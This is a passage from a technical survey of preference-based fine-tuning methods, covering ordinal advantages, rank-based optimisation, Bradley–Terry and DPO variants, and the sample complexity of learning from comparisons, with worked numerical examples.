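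To limit the effect of this noise, Patel and colleagues split each grade into yes-or-no questions: is it at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to 10? An answer with a grade of 4 passes the first four thresholds and fails the rest. At each threshold, ODRPO gives a pass the value 1 and a fail the value 0, subtracts the share of the group that passed, and divides by the standard deviation. An answer's advantage is the sum of the results over all thresholds. (Another version divides by the share that passed instead.)

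ODRPO keeps much of the spacing between the grades, even though the O in its name stands for "ordinal". If A, B and C have grades of 1, 2 and 3, their advantages are −2.12, 0 and 2.12. If C's grade rises to 4, the advantages become −2.83, −0.71 and 3.54. The order is the same, but C's lead over B has doubled because two thresholds now separate them instead of one. In this small group, ODRPO's advantages are a multiple of GRPO's.

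In larger groups, dividing by the standard deviation makes a threshold that one answer in eight passes count about 1.5 times as much as one that four in eight pass. Patel and colleagues also propose weights that more than offset this. The weight for threshold k is √k × [0.1 + 4p(1 − p)], where p is the share of the group that passes. It is larger for thresholds that about half the group passes and for higher grades. These weights change the spacing but don't remove it, so the advantages still depend on more than the order.

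The argument for splitting is that it keeps errors local. If the grader gives an answer 7 instead of 6, only the results at the threshold of 7 change, whereas in GRPO the error alters the mean and standard deviation that every advantage depends on. A large error still has a large effect. If seven answers get a 5 and the eighth mistakenly gets a 9, four thresholds separate it from the others, so the unweighted advantages are four times GRPO's before a final rescaling over the whole batch.

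### Ranking whole policies

Evolution strategies rank whole policies, whereas the methods so far rank responses to one prompt. They make several slightly altered copies of the policy's weights, test each copy, and move the weights towards the copies that did best. They don't need to calculate a gradient, so they also work when the reward comes from a simulator or a person.

Here, using ranks does not change which policy is best, because an increasing function of expected reward has its maximum at the same weights as expected reward. The ranking already accounts for trade-offs between prompts, so the sizes of the reward gaps can affect only how fast the learner reaches the best policy. This argument requires a ranking by expected reward. If the learner tests each policy only once and luck plays a part, the ranking may favour a policy that usually does slightly better over one with a higher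 average.

The best-known rank-based evolution strategy is CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). In each round, it draws a group of candidates from a normal distribution around the policy's current weights and ranks them. It then updates the distribution using only this ranking, not the reward values. The new centre is a weighted average of the better candidates, with weights fixed in advance for each rank. CMA-ES also changes the shape of the distribution so that later candidates vary more in the directions where the good ones lay, and adjusts the overall size of the variations.

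Describing the shape of the distribution requires a matrix with one row and one column for every weight. With 10,000 weights the matrix has 100 million entries, and with billions of weights it would be far too large to store.

### Estimating a direction from ranks

*Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* (Tang, Rybin and Chang, 2023) presents ZO-RankSGD, a method that does not use the matrix. It uses a ranking to estimate which way to move the weights, then takes a step in that direction, as gradient descent does. "Zeroth-order" means that the method uses no derivatives.

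In each round, the method adds m small random vectors to the current weights, one at a time, and asks for a ranking of the m resulting policies. For every pair whose order it learns, it subtracts the vector of the worse policy from that of the better one. The average of these differences is the direction of the step. With a full ranking of five policies there are ten pairs, and the average works out as

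0.4 × best + 0.2 × second − 0.2 × fourth − 0.4 × worst

where each name stands for that policy's random vector. These weights are evenly spaced, just like GOPO's advantages for a group of five, which are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2.

On average, the direction points towards higher reward. For small changes to the weights, the better of two policies is nearly always the one whose vector points further along the gradient, so subtracting the worse policy's vector from the better one's gives a direction that also points along the gradient. Tang and colleagues prove this with an error term that grows with the size of the random vectors and the curvature of the reward. Smaller vectors give a more accurate direction, but they may make the results too similar for a person to rank.

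A ranking doesn't show how steep the slope is, so the learner has to choose the step length another way. Tang and colleagues suggest trying several lengths and asking which result is best, with the current weights among the options. If the current weights are best, the step has failed, and the user can see this without knowing any reward values.

If the reward is smooth and has an upper limit, the smallest gradient found in T rounds shrinks in proportion to √(d/T), where d is the number of weights. The method therefore approaches a point where the reward is locally flat, which may not be the best policy.

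People may prefer to rank only the top few of a large group, but this makes the estimate noisier. A full ranking of ten policies gives a better estimate than picking the best of 100, even though it provides 45 comparisons rather than 99. The 99 comparisons all involve the same winner and so share its random error. In the bound that Tang and colleagues derive, the noise term for such shared errors is 0.99 for the group of 100 and 0.36 for the group of ten. In their experiments, the full ranking of ten also led to faster progress.

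They also compared ZO-RankSGD with ZO-SGD, a similar method that uses the exact values. On two standard test functions with 100 variables, the two methods made about the same progress, and both beat CMA-ES. The researchers then trained simple controllers, with 18 to 108 weights, for three simulated robots, ranking or scoring five controllers at a time. ZO-RankSGD again did about as well as ZO-SGD, and CMA-ES did clearly worse. The groups of five may have put CMA-ES at a disadvantage, since it has to learn a whole matrix from them.

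So little is lost because, when the random vectors are small and normally distributed, the rewards of the altered policies are also close to normally distributed. The correlation between a normally distributed value and its quantile is √(3/π), or about 0.98, so evenly spaced weights are almost the same as weights based on the values. In large groups, the learner needs only about 5% more random vectors to estimate the direction as well as it would with exact rewards. This doesn't apply to single responses from a language model, whose rewards can be very unevenly spread, as in the earlier case of one excellent response in a hundred.

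The robot experiments also compared learning from rankings with SCOBO, which learns from separate pairwise comparisons. A full ranking of five controllers implies ten pairwise comparisons. It gave better results than SCOBO with four comparisons, which also used five controllers, but worse results than SCOBO with ten comparisons, which used eleven controllers.

To simulate mistakes in the ranking, Tang and colleagues added random noise to the values of the two test functions before ranking them. ZO-RankSGD performed about as well as ZO-SGD on one function and better on the other. They suggest that mild noise alters every value but often leaves the ranks unchanged.

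They also tried the method on Stable Diffusion, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture. They adjusted the 576 numbers of that noise and left the generator unchanged. In each round, a person ranked the best of six pictures. After 10 to 20 rounds, hands and eyes looked more realistic, and one picture included the orange juice that the prompt had asked for. Some pictures got worse when the ranking came instead from a model that scores how well a picture matches its prompt. These results are weaker evidence than the tests with a known reward, because the researchers did the ranking themselves and show only selected examples.

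## Estimating reward differences from noisy comparisons

Repeated yes-or-no judgements of the same two responses can reveal the size of the reward difference if the judgements reverse often when the rewards are close and rarely when they are far apart. The learner also has to know exactly how the frequency of each choice depends on the difference.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual assumption is the model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

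probability of choosing y over y′ = logistic( r(x,y) − r(x,y′) )

where logistic(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the gap grows. Writing p for the probability and solving for the gap gives

r(x,y) − r(x,y′) = log[ p/(1 − p) ]

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the choice. A 73% preference means a gap of 1, and a 95% preference means a gap of about 3. For the two sets of rewards in the running example, the model predicts these frequencies:

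| Choice | Rewards 0, 1, 3 | Rewards 0, 1, 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| B over A | 73% | 73% |
| C over B | 88% | 55% |
| C over A | 95% | 77% |

The ranking is the same in both columns, but enough repeated judgements would show a learner which rewards are the true ones.

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) uses a standard derivation of the Bradley–Terry model. The derivation assumes that a judge's impression of each response is its reward plus a random error, and that the judge picks the response with the higher total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

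The size of the errors sets the unit of reward. If more careful judges made errors half as large, the learner would infer gaps twice as large for the same responses, which has the same effect on the target policy as halving beta. With no errors, every preference is unanimous and the learner can infer only the ranking.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on people's choices. It does without the separate reward model of the usual two-stage method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Like REBEL, it uses the fact that Z(x) cancels when two responses share a prompt. Any policy π implies a reward gap between two responses:

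g(y,y′) = beta × { log[ π(y|x) / ref(y|x) ] − log[ π(y′|x) / ref(y′|x) ] }

For the target policy, g equals the true gap. Putting g into the Bradley–Terry model gives a predicted probability for each recorded choice, and DPO makes the recorded choices as probable as it can by minimising the average of

−log logistic( g(winner, loser) )

The gradient of this loss fits the implied gap to how often people choose each response. Each recorded choice pushes the gap towards the winner, with a weight proportional to the probability the policy currently gives the opposite choice. Suppose people choose B over A 73% of the time and the implied gap has reached 1. Each choice of B then has a weight of 0.27, and each choice of A has a weight of 0.73. The total push is 0.73 × 0.27 towards B and 0.27 × 0.73 towards A, so the two cancel and the gap stays at 1. With equal weights, the push towards B would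 always be larger and the gap would grow without limit. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weights could make a language model's text degenerate.

DPO reaches the same target policy as exact values would if the Bradley–Terry model is right, the policy can take any probabilities, and unlimited comparisons link all the responses. If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, DPO finds the reward differences that best fit the choices under that model, which may differ from the true ones. Fitting a separate reward model first does not avoid this problem. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove that this two-stage method has the same best policy as DPO whether or not the Bradley–Terry model holds, provided that some finite rewards fit the choices best.

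### When preferences are unanimous

If everyone prefers B to A, the log-odds are infinite. The target policy then gives A a probability of zero, however large beta is. Azar and colleagues point out that the KL penalty therefore has less effect as preferences approach unanimity. Small samples make this worse. If 80% of people prefer B, three judges will all choose B about half the time.

In one simulation, Azar and colleagues trained DPO on three responses, with one comparison of each pair. The first response beat both others, and DPO gave it all the probability at every penalty weight they tried. The two-stage method can be more robust because developers usually regularise the reward model, which keeps the estimated reward differences finite.

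Azar and colleagues propose an alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the log-odds with the probability of winning. Raising that probability from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to the log-odds as raising it from 50% to 91%, but it adds only 0.009 to the probability itself. The IPO objective is

probability that a response from π beats one from μ − beta × KL(π ‖ ref)

where μ is the distribution that the opposing responses come from. This is the usual KL-regularised objective with each response's win rate as its reward, so the target is proportional to ref × exp(win rate/beta). As *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) emphasises, it depends on μ as well as on the reference policy.

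Win rates have an upper limit, so the penalty always has some effect. Suppose there are two responses, μ and the reference policy both give them equal probability, and everyone prefers the first. If we count a response as tying with itself, the first has a win rate of 0.75 and the second 0.25. IPO gives the first response a probability of logistic(0.5/beta), which is 62% when beta is 1 and 99% when beta is 0.1. DPO gives it 100% in both cases.

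In practice, IPO minimises the average over recorded choices of

{ log[ π(winner|x) / ref(winner|x) ] − log[ π(loser|x) / ref(loser|x) ] − 1/(2 × beta) }²

Each choice therefore counts as a reward gap of one half in the winner's favour. Contradictory choices are averaged, so if A and B are the only responses and B wins 73% of the time, the gap is 0.73 × 0.5 − 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.23 in B's favour.

IPO avoids infinite reward gaps because it no longer tries to estimate the true gaps. If C's reward in the running example rose from 3 to 30, its win rate against the reference policy would rise only from 0.84 to 0.90. If judgements were noiseless and μ were the reference policy, the win rates would equal the quantile rewards of the previous section, apart from the treatment of ties. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) criticises IPO for controlling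 the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not how far each one moves from the reference policy, a weakness it shares with other methods that use stored pairs.

### One comparison per pair

Real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any two responses, as Whitfill and Slocum note, so the chosen response wins 100% of the observed comparisons for that pair. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out that fitting such data perfectly with the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite reward difference for every pair.

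The inferred reward gaps are finite when the network generalises across pairs. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs of answers, each pair for a different prompt. In each pair, one answer cites a source and the other does not. People chose the answer with a source in 800 pairs. A network that cannot tell these pairs apart will predict an 80% chance that people choose the answer with a source, which corresponds to a gap of 1.39. A network that memorises the choices will push every gap towards infinity, in favour of the source in 800 pairs and against it in 200. The inferred gaps therefore depend on the network and how long it is trained, as well as on people's preferences.

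Pooling comparisons from different pairs also distorts the estimate of the average reward gap. If the true preference probability is 95% for half the pairs and 50% for the other half, the average gap is 1.47, but the pooled frequency of 72.5% corresponds to a gap of 0.97.

### Frequency and importance

When people prefer one response very often, the difference isn't always important. In one of Whitfill and Slocum's examples, the worse response differs from the better one only by an obvious spelling mistake. In another, the worse response gives dangerously wrong medical advice. People would reject the worse response nearly every time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns both the same large reward difference.

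The model goes wrong here because it assumes that judges' errors are typically the same size for every pair. A spelling mistake matters little, but it is so easy to spot that the errors are even smaller than the reward gap. A subtle factual mistake may matter a great deal, yet the response containing it may lose only 60% of the time because most judges miss the mistake. Collecting more judgements gives a more precise estimate of the ratio of the gap to the typical error, but cannot separate the two.

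Whitfill and Slocum also report that the amounts people say they would pay for better answers are more tightly bunched than a logistic distribution, and they take this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. This evidence is weak because the model describes errors in repeated judgements of one pair, not how reward gaps vary between pairs.

### Other models of choice

A link function converts the reward gap between two options into the probability that one is chosen over the other. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) lists several alternatives to the logistic function, each of which follows from a different distribution of errors. Normally distributed errors give the probit model, while the Cauchy model allows for occasional huge errors. The table shows the gap a learner would infer under each model,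 in units where a 73% preference means a gap of 1.

| Frequency of choice | Bradley–Terry | Probit | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 2.7 | 7.1 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 3.8 | 36 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5.0 | 359 |

The choice of model matters most when people nearly always agree. Telling 99% agreement from 99.9% takes hundreds of judgements of the same pair, so ordinary datasets can't show which column is right in this range. A small beta magnifies any error in the estimated gap, because the target policy depends on exp(gap/beta).

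### Preferences that fit no reward function

Sometimes no set of rewards reproduces people's choices under the Bradley–Terry model. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse how DPO behaves in this case in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. The model sets the log-odds of each choice equal to a difference in rewards, so log-odds must add up as those differences do. If people choose B over A 73% of the time (log-odds of 1) and C over B 88% of the time (log-odds of 2), as in the running example, they must choose C over A 95% of the time (log-odds of 3). If they instead choose C over A only 88% of the time, their preferences still form a consistent ranking, but no rewards for A, B and C fit all three frequencies.

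If the dataset compares each pair equally often, DPO settles on a compromise:

| Choice | Observed frequency | DPO's prediction | Gap from log-odds | DPO's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 73% | 69% | 1 | 0.80 |
| C over B | 88% | 84% | 2 | 1.66 |
| C over A | 88% | 92% | 2 | 2.46 |

A larger network would not reduce this error, because it comes from giving each response a single reward. Wills and colleagues measure the error by adding up the log-odds around each triangle of responses and averaging the squares of these sums. Each sum would be zero if the Bradley–Terry model held. They prove an upper bound on DPO's excess loss that has one term for this error and another, which a larger network can shrink, for the limits of the network.

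Other ways of fitting the rewards give other compromises. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses the rewards whose differences are closest to the log-odds in squared error. In this example, those differences would be 0.67, 1.67 and 2.33.

All these fits still rank A, B and C correctly. In general, Wills and colleagues show that a small excess loss limits how often DPO favours the wrong response in a pair. The share of judgements it predicts correctly is at most √(2 × excess loss) below the best possible share, so an excess loss of 0.02 allows a shortfall of up to 20 percentage points. They caution that favouring a response in this sense only means raising its probability relative to the other one.

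Disagreement between people is one source of preferences that don't fit any reward function. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) notes that people who are each consistent can have inconsistent preferences on average. For example, two thirds of a group may prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

### When the network cannot express the reward

DPO can also fail when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right and comparisons are unlimited, because its derivation assumes the policy can assign any probabilities to the responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy starts with equal probabilities and has only one adjustable weight, θ. Its probabilities are proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, so making the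 first response more probable makes the second less probable.

Suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. The first is better by 1, and with beta at 1, DPO matches this gap by setting θ close to 1. The probabilities become about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The second response is the best but now has a probability of only 0.09, and the expected reward has fallen from 2 to 1.85. Maximising the KL-regularised objective with the true rewards would move θ the other way, and could never lower the expected reward, because staying at the reference policy is always an option.

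If the policy could assign any probabilities to responses, the mix of pairs in the dataset would not matter with unlimited data. For a real network, the mix can determine which response the policy favours.

To correct this, Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds extra variables to the implied rewards during training. These variables can account for the parts of the reward that the network can't express. They are restricted to changes in reward that would not affect the best policy close to the starting point. In the example, they could account for the first response's lead over the third, leaving θ to fit the comparisons between the first and second. Gopalan and colleagues report that AuxDPO consistently matched held-out human preferences better than DPO when they fine-tuned language models.

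### Adding known gaps to DPO

Some datasets include scores as well as choices, so the learner need not infer the gaps from frequencies alone. ODPO, or DPO with an offset, is the method that Amini and colleagues developed for such data. It minimises the average of

−log logistic( g(winner, loser) − offset )

The offset is a number alpha times an increasing function of the difference between the two scores. When alpha is zero, the loss is the same as DPO's. Amini and colleagues mainly used an alpha of 1 and the logarithm as the function.

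A score difference of 2 then gives an offset of 0.69, and a difference of 0.1 gives −2.30. At the start of training, when g is zero, a pair whose scores differ by d has a weight of d/(1 + d), so the first pair has a weight of 0.67 and the second 0.09. DPO would give both a weight of 0.5.

ODPO's offset affects how hard training pushes two responses apart, but it doesn't set a point at which to stop. If the response with the higher score always wins, the loss keeps falling as g grows, so, as in DPO, no finite g minimises it. By contrast, REBEL's squared error is smallest when g equals the reward difference. ODPO therefore uses the sizes of the reward differences but may not reach the target policy they define.

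Amini and colleagues tested ODPO on small, older models. When they trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 or 9,000 pairs to write less toxic text, ODPO cut toxicity by almost half, while DPO barely reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, the two methods were closer. In tests on summarising 100 Reddit posts, GPT-4 picked ODPO's summary over DPO's in 48% to 62% of comparisons, depending on how randomly the models sampled their text. Most of these results are too close to 50% to show a difference.

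### Comparing slightly altered policies

The same conversion from frequencies to gaps works for whole policies. Zhang and Ying use it to estimate the direction in which expected reward rises, without fitting a reward model. Their method, zeroth-order policy gradient (ZPG), repeats five steps:

1. Choose a random direction v and move the policy's weights a distance δ along it.
2. Run the original policy and the altered one N times each, and pair up their trajectories.
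3. Ask M people which trajectory in each pair is better.
4. Convert each pair's vote share into a reward gap by inverting the link function. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap is the log-odds.
5. Average the N gaps, multiply by d/δ, where d is the number of weights, and move the original weights along v by an amount proportional to the result.

The average gap estimates how much higher the altered policy's expected reward is than the current policy's. If the average gap is negative, the step goes in the opposite direction. ZO-RankSGD, from the previous section, takes similar steps but assumes an error-free ranking of the policies. ZPG uses noisy judgements of single trajectories and also estimates how steep the slope of the expected reward is.

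ZPG has to convert the votes for each pair into a reward difference separately. Suppose the altered policy's trajectory is worse by 1 in eight pairs out of ten and better by 5 in the other two. Its average reward is higher by 0.2, but under the Bradley–Terry model it would receive only 41% of the votes, so pooling them would move the weights in the wrong direction.

A unanimous vote would give an infinite gap here too. Zhang and Ying assume that rewards lie within a known range and cap each vote share at the level the largest possible gap would produce.

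The distance δ must not be too small, because the errors in the estimated gaps do not shrink with δ and dividing by δ magnifies them. Zhang and Ying therefore choose a moderate distance. They prove that the method approaches a point where expected reward is locally flat, although their bound on the number of votes grows with the eighth power of the number of weights.

The first test of ZPG used a simulated agent that moves around a grid of 25 squares, some of which carry rewards or penalties. Each move had a 40% chance of going in the opposite direction. For every update, 1,000 simulated judges voted on each of 1,000 pairs of trajectories. In a second test, the votes followed a different link function, the Weibull model, which depends on the order in which the judges see the trajectories. ZPG used the correct link function in both tests, while the other methods always assumed the Bradley–Terry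 model.

| Method | Average return, Bradley–Terry votes | Average return, Weibull votes |
|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1.94 | 2.13 |
| Reward model and PPO | 1.80 | 1.72 |
| DPO with fresh samples | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| DPO with stored data | −4.13 | −4.25 |

Each figure has a margin of about 0.09. DPO did poorly partly because its formula assumes that an action always has the same result, which isn't true when moves are random. Assuming the wrong link function worsened the other methods' results very little. But the test used only one small grid, and Zhang and Ying infer from the results that the Weibull function is not fundamentally different from the logistic one.

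## How much data each kind of information requires

A method's sample complexity is the amount of data it needs to reach, with high probability, a policy within a chosen distance ε of the best one. In fine-tuning with human feedback, the relevant counts are the responses the model generates, the questions people answer, and the optimisation steps. People's answers are usually the scarcest. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, point out that OpenAI trained InstructGPT on only about 30,000 pieces of human feedback, a tiny amount compared with the text its base model had learned from.

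### Counting comparisons

Suppose that one response has a reward D higher than another, and that people choose between them n times. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the better response wins with probability s(D), where s is the logistic function. The observed share of wins has a standard error of √[s(1 − s)/n]. To turn an error in the share into an error in the gap, we divide by the slope of the logistic function, which is also s(1 − s). The estimated gap therefore has a standard error of 1/√[n × s(1 − s)], and bringing this down to 0.1 takes

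n = 1 / [ 0.01 × s(D) × (1 − s(D)) ]

| Reward gap D | Better response wins | Comparisons needed | Pairs of noisy scores needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 400 | 330 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 2,200 | 330 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 40,500 | 330 |

With a reward gap of 6, the worse response wins about once in 400 comparisons. In 40,500 comparisons it wins about 100 times, and the estimate of the gap depends on counting those wins.

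The last column uses the derivation of the Bradley–Terry model from random errors. Suppose the judge reported both impressions as numbers, errors included, instead of only naming the higher one. The learner could then average the differences, which have a variance of π²/3, about 3.3, whatever the gap. When two responses are equally good, a choice is almost as informative as a pair of noisy scores. When the gap is 6, the learner needs more than 120 times as many choices as pairs of scores. With noiseless scores, one score for each response gives the gap exactly.

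### Why the reward range matters

The factor 1/[s(1 − s)] equals 2 + exp(D) + exp(−D), so the number of comparisons needed to measure a gap directly grows exponentially with its size. A proof that covers every possible pair has to allow for the largest gap. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that, in all earlier guarantees for methods that collect comparisons during training, the amount of data required grew exponentially with the range of the rewards, R.

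They argue that this is a weakness of the methods themselves and not just the result of a loose mathematical analysis. Many of these methods compare each new response with one from the reference policy. Suppose the reference response has a reward of 0 and two new responses have rewards of 6 and 7. The new responses beat it 99.75% and 99.91% of the time. Telling the two new responses apart at two standard errors takes about 12,000 comparisons with the reference response, but only about 20 comparisons with each other.

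A learner can also measure a large gap in stages. Measuring a gap of 12 directly to within 0.1 takes 16 million comparisons. If there are intermediate responses 2.4 apart, the learner can measure the five smaller gaps and add them up, reaching the same precision with about 33,000 comparisons in total.

SE-POPO, the method Chen and colleagues propose, also works in stages. In each stage, one response in every pair comes from the policy in training and the other from a fixed partner policy, which is the reference policy at first. Training adds a bonus for policies that might win more often against the partner, which encourages the learner to try responses it is unsure about. The resulting policy becomes the partner for the next stage. While the partner is far worse than the best policy, any policy that beats it almost as often as the best policy does must be better than the partner by at least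 a constant amount. After about R stages, the partner is good enough that comparisons against it can tell the best responses apart.

Chen and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons then grows as R^7/ε², multiplied by the number of features that describe the preferences. Their main proof assumes that preference probabilities are linear in these features, and it requires a very small KL penalty. Ignoring constants, R^7 is smaller than exp(R) only when R exceeds about 21, so the theorem mainly describes how the number of comparisons grows when the range R is very wide.

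The SE-POPO experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on preferences supplied by a reward model. After three rounds, SE-POPO scored 40.1% on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0, against 38.2% for XPO, an earlier method with an exploration bonus, and 36.1% for iterative DPO. On new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts, the win rates were much closer, at 73.3%, 73.0% and 72.4%. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a separate line of research that optimises win rates instead of rewards to avoid the exponential dependence.

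### Reducing comparisons to rewards

Another approach is to convert comparisons into estimated rewards and give those to an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, do this with what they call a preference-to-reward interface. It starts with a set of candidate reward functions and one trajectory, τ0, from a random policy. Whenever the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory τ, the interface follows these steps:

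1. Check how much the candidates disagree about the difference in reward between τ and τ0.
2. If they nearly agree, return that difference without asking anyone.
3. If they disagree, ask people to compare τ with τ0 a fixed number of times, m.
4. Convert the share of votes into a reward difference by inverting the link function, and return it.
5. Discard the candidates that fit the measured differences badly.

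The algorithm receives every reward minus the reward of τ0, a constant shift that leaves the best policy unchanged.

The algorithm needs no more trajectories than it would with true rewards, provided that it can tolerate small errors in them. The number of comparisons is, up to constants and logarithms,

d² / (α² × g²)

Here g is the reward error that the algorithm tolerates, and α is the smallest slope of the link function over the possible range of reward gaps. The eluder dimension, d, measures how many trajectories the learner may have to evaluate before its candidate reward functions agree on the rest. The algorithm requests comparisons for at most d trajectories and needs m comparisons for each, where m is proportional to d/(α² × g²).

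If people judged every trajectory, their workload would grow with the length of training, and the algorithm would have to wait for them at each step. If the learner fitted a complete reward function first, it would have to explore the whole environment to find trajectories worth judging. With the interface, people instead judge few trajectories but compare each one many times, so the comparisons can still outnumber the trajectories collected. For a problem with S states, A actions and H steps, one version by Wang and colleagues needs about H³SA/ε² trajectories and H²S²A²/(α²ε²) comparisons.

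Under the Bradley–Terry model, 1/α is 2 + exp(H) + exp(−H) when gaps can be as large as H, so the data required still grows exponentially with H. Comparing everything with one random trajectory is the same practice that Chen and colleagues criticise. The bound is also pessimistic, because its proof assumes that a vote share of 99.75% is as noisy as one of 50%. As a result, the bound has 1/α² where the calculation above has 1/α, a difference of a factor of about 400 at a gap of 6.

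Asking people to rank K trajectories at once could reduce the number of questions by a factor of up to about K, because each ranking contains K/2 separate pairs. Wang and colleagues doubt that human rankings would save this much in practice. Their calculation assumes that a person ranks many copies of the same two trajectories in one list, and that the order of each pair of copies is a new, independent judgement.

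### Two cases where no amount of data is enough

The interface requires a known link function with a slope of at least α. Wang and colleagues prove two lemmas to show why.

**An unknown link function.** Suppose that people prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 in 70% of comparisons, 2 to 3 in 80%, and 1 to 3 in 90.3%. The logistic function fits these frequencies if the rewards are 0.847, 0 and −1.386. Another link function, made of straight lines, fits them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Now let the learner choose between outcome 2 for certain and a gamble that gives outcome 1 with probability 0.61 and outcome 3 otherwise. The gamble averages −0.024 under the first set of rewards and 0.005 under the second, so the best choice depends on which link function is right. (The published proof has the two probabilities the other way round, in which case the certain outcome is better under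 both.)

The choice in this example reverses only if the probability of outcome 1 lies between 0.60 and 0.62, and a wrong choice lowers the expected reward only slightly. The example proves that the best policy can be impossible to identify, but not that an approximate link function usually leads to a bad one.

If people always choose the better outcome, the link function is a step with no minimum slope, and the learner can infer only a ranking from their choices. The best option then depends on reward gaps that the learner can't see, as in the earlier choice between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. In Wang and colleagues' example, the gamble is worth 0.25 less than the certain outcome under one set of rewards and 0.25 more under another, so a wrong choice loses far more reward than in the first lemma.

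### Dueling bandits and selective questions

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of K options and receives a noisy reward. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options each time and sees only which one wins. Regret is the learner's total shortfall compared with always picking the best option, and in the dueling version it includes the shortfalls of both chosen options.

Suppose that the best option beats each of the others with probability ½ + Δ, and that each use of a worse option adds about Δ to the regret. Over T rounds, the learner needs on the order of (log T)/Δ² duels to rule out one option safely, so a rough estimate of the total regret for K options is on the order of K × (log T)/Δ. An ordinary bandit with noisy rewards that differ by Δ has regret of the same form. If the options can be arbitrarily close, the worst-case regret grows as √T in both problems.

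Wu and Sun extend this approach to problems with many steps in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Their algorithm also limits the number of human comparisons. In each round it generates one trajectory with its latest policy and one with the policy before. It then draws random pairs of reward functions that are plausible given the data so far, and calculates how much the two functions in a pair differ, on average, in the reward gap they give between the trajectories. A human compares the trajectories only if this average difference exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold reduces the number of comparisons but increases regret, and Wu and Sun prove that their trade-off between the two is close to the best possible.

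Their advice on choosing pairs complements that of Chen and colleagues. Two trajectories from the same policy become more alike as the policy converges, so comparing them provides little information. Comparing the current policy's trajectories with those of an older, slightly worse policy is more informative than comparing them with each other or with those of a very weak policy.

### Optimisation by comparisons

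The learner can also compare settings of a whole system, as an optician does by asking whether each new lens is better or worse. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, work out how fast any such method can improve. They consider functions with a single lowest point and a bowl-like shape (strongly convex functions), where lower values are better. A comparison of two settings gives the right answer with probability at least

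½ + μ × |difference in value|^(κ−1)

up to some maximum. The exponent κ describes how quickly the answers become unreliable as the two settings get closer. If each comparison is between two values with normally distributed noise, κ is 2.

With n adjustable numbers and T questions, Jamieson and colleagues prove these limits on the remaining error, ignoring constants:

| What the learner sees | No method can do better than | Their comparison method reaches |
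|---|---|---|
| Noisy values | √(n/T) | √(n³/T) |
| Comparisons with κ = 2 | √(n/T) | √(n³/T) |
| Comparisons with κ = 1 | exp(−cT/n) | exp(−c√(T/n)) |

Here c is a positive constant that can differ between entries. To prove each lower bound, Jamieson and colleagues construct a set of functions that have different lowest points but nearly the same values. They then calculate how many answers any learner would need to tell the functions apart.

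Cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many questions, whether the learner sees noisy values or only the results of comparisons with κ = 2, so seeing the values doesn't improve the rate in T. Noisy gradients would improve it, since the error then shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The earlier calculation suggests why comparisons do so well. Close to the best setting, all the candidates are nearly equal, and a choice between nearly equal options is almost as informative as two noisy scores. In the last row, people give the right answer with the same probability however close the settings are, so small differences are no harder to detect than large ones.

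Unlike ZO-RankSGD, which assumes error-free rankings, the method of Jamieson and colleagues allows for wrong comparisons by repeating them along one coordinate at a time. Its optimisation error is larger than the lower bound by a factor of n, the number of parameters, which would be a large gap for a network with billions of weights.

### What the penalty changes

For the KL-regularised objective, a policy falls short of the best value by beta times its KL divergence from the target. If the estimated gap between two responses is off by a small amount e, the loss is about

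p(1 − p) × e² / (2 × beta)

where p is the target probability of one of the two. With p at one half and beta at 1, an error of 0.1 costs only 0.00125. Four times as many comparisons would halve e and so cut the loss to a quarter. The loss therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/n and not 1/√n.

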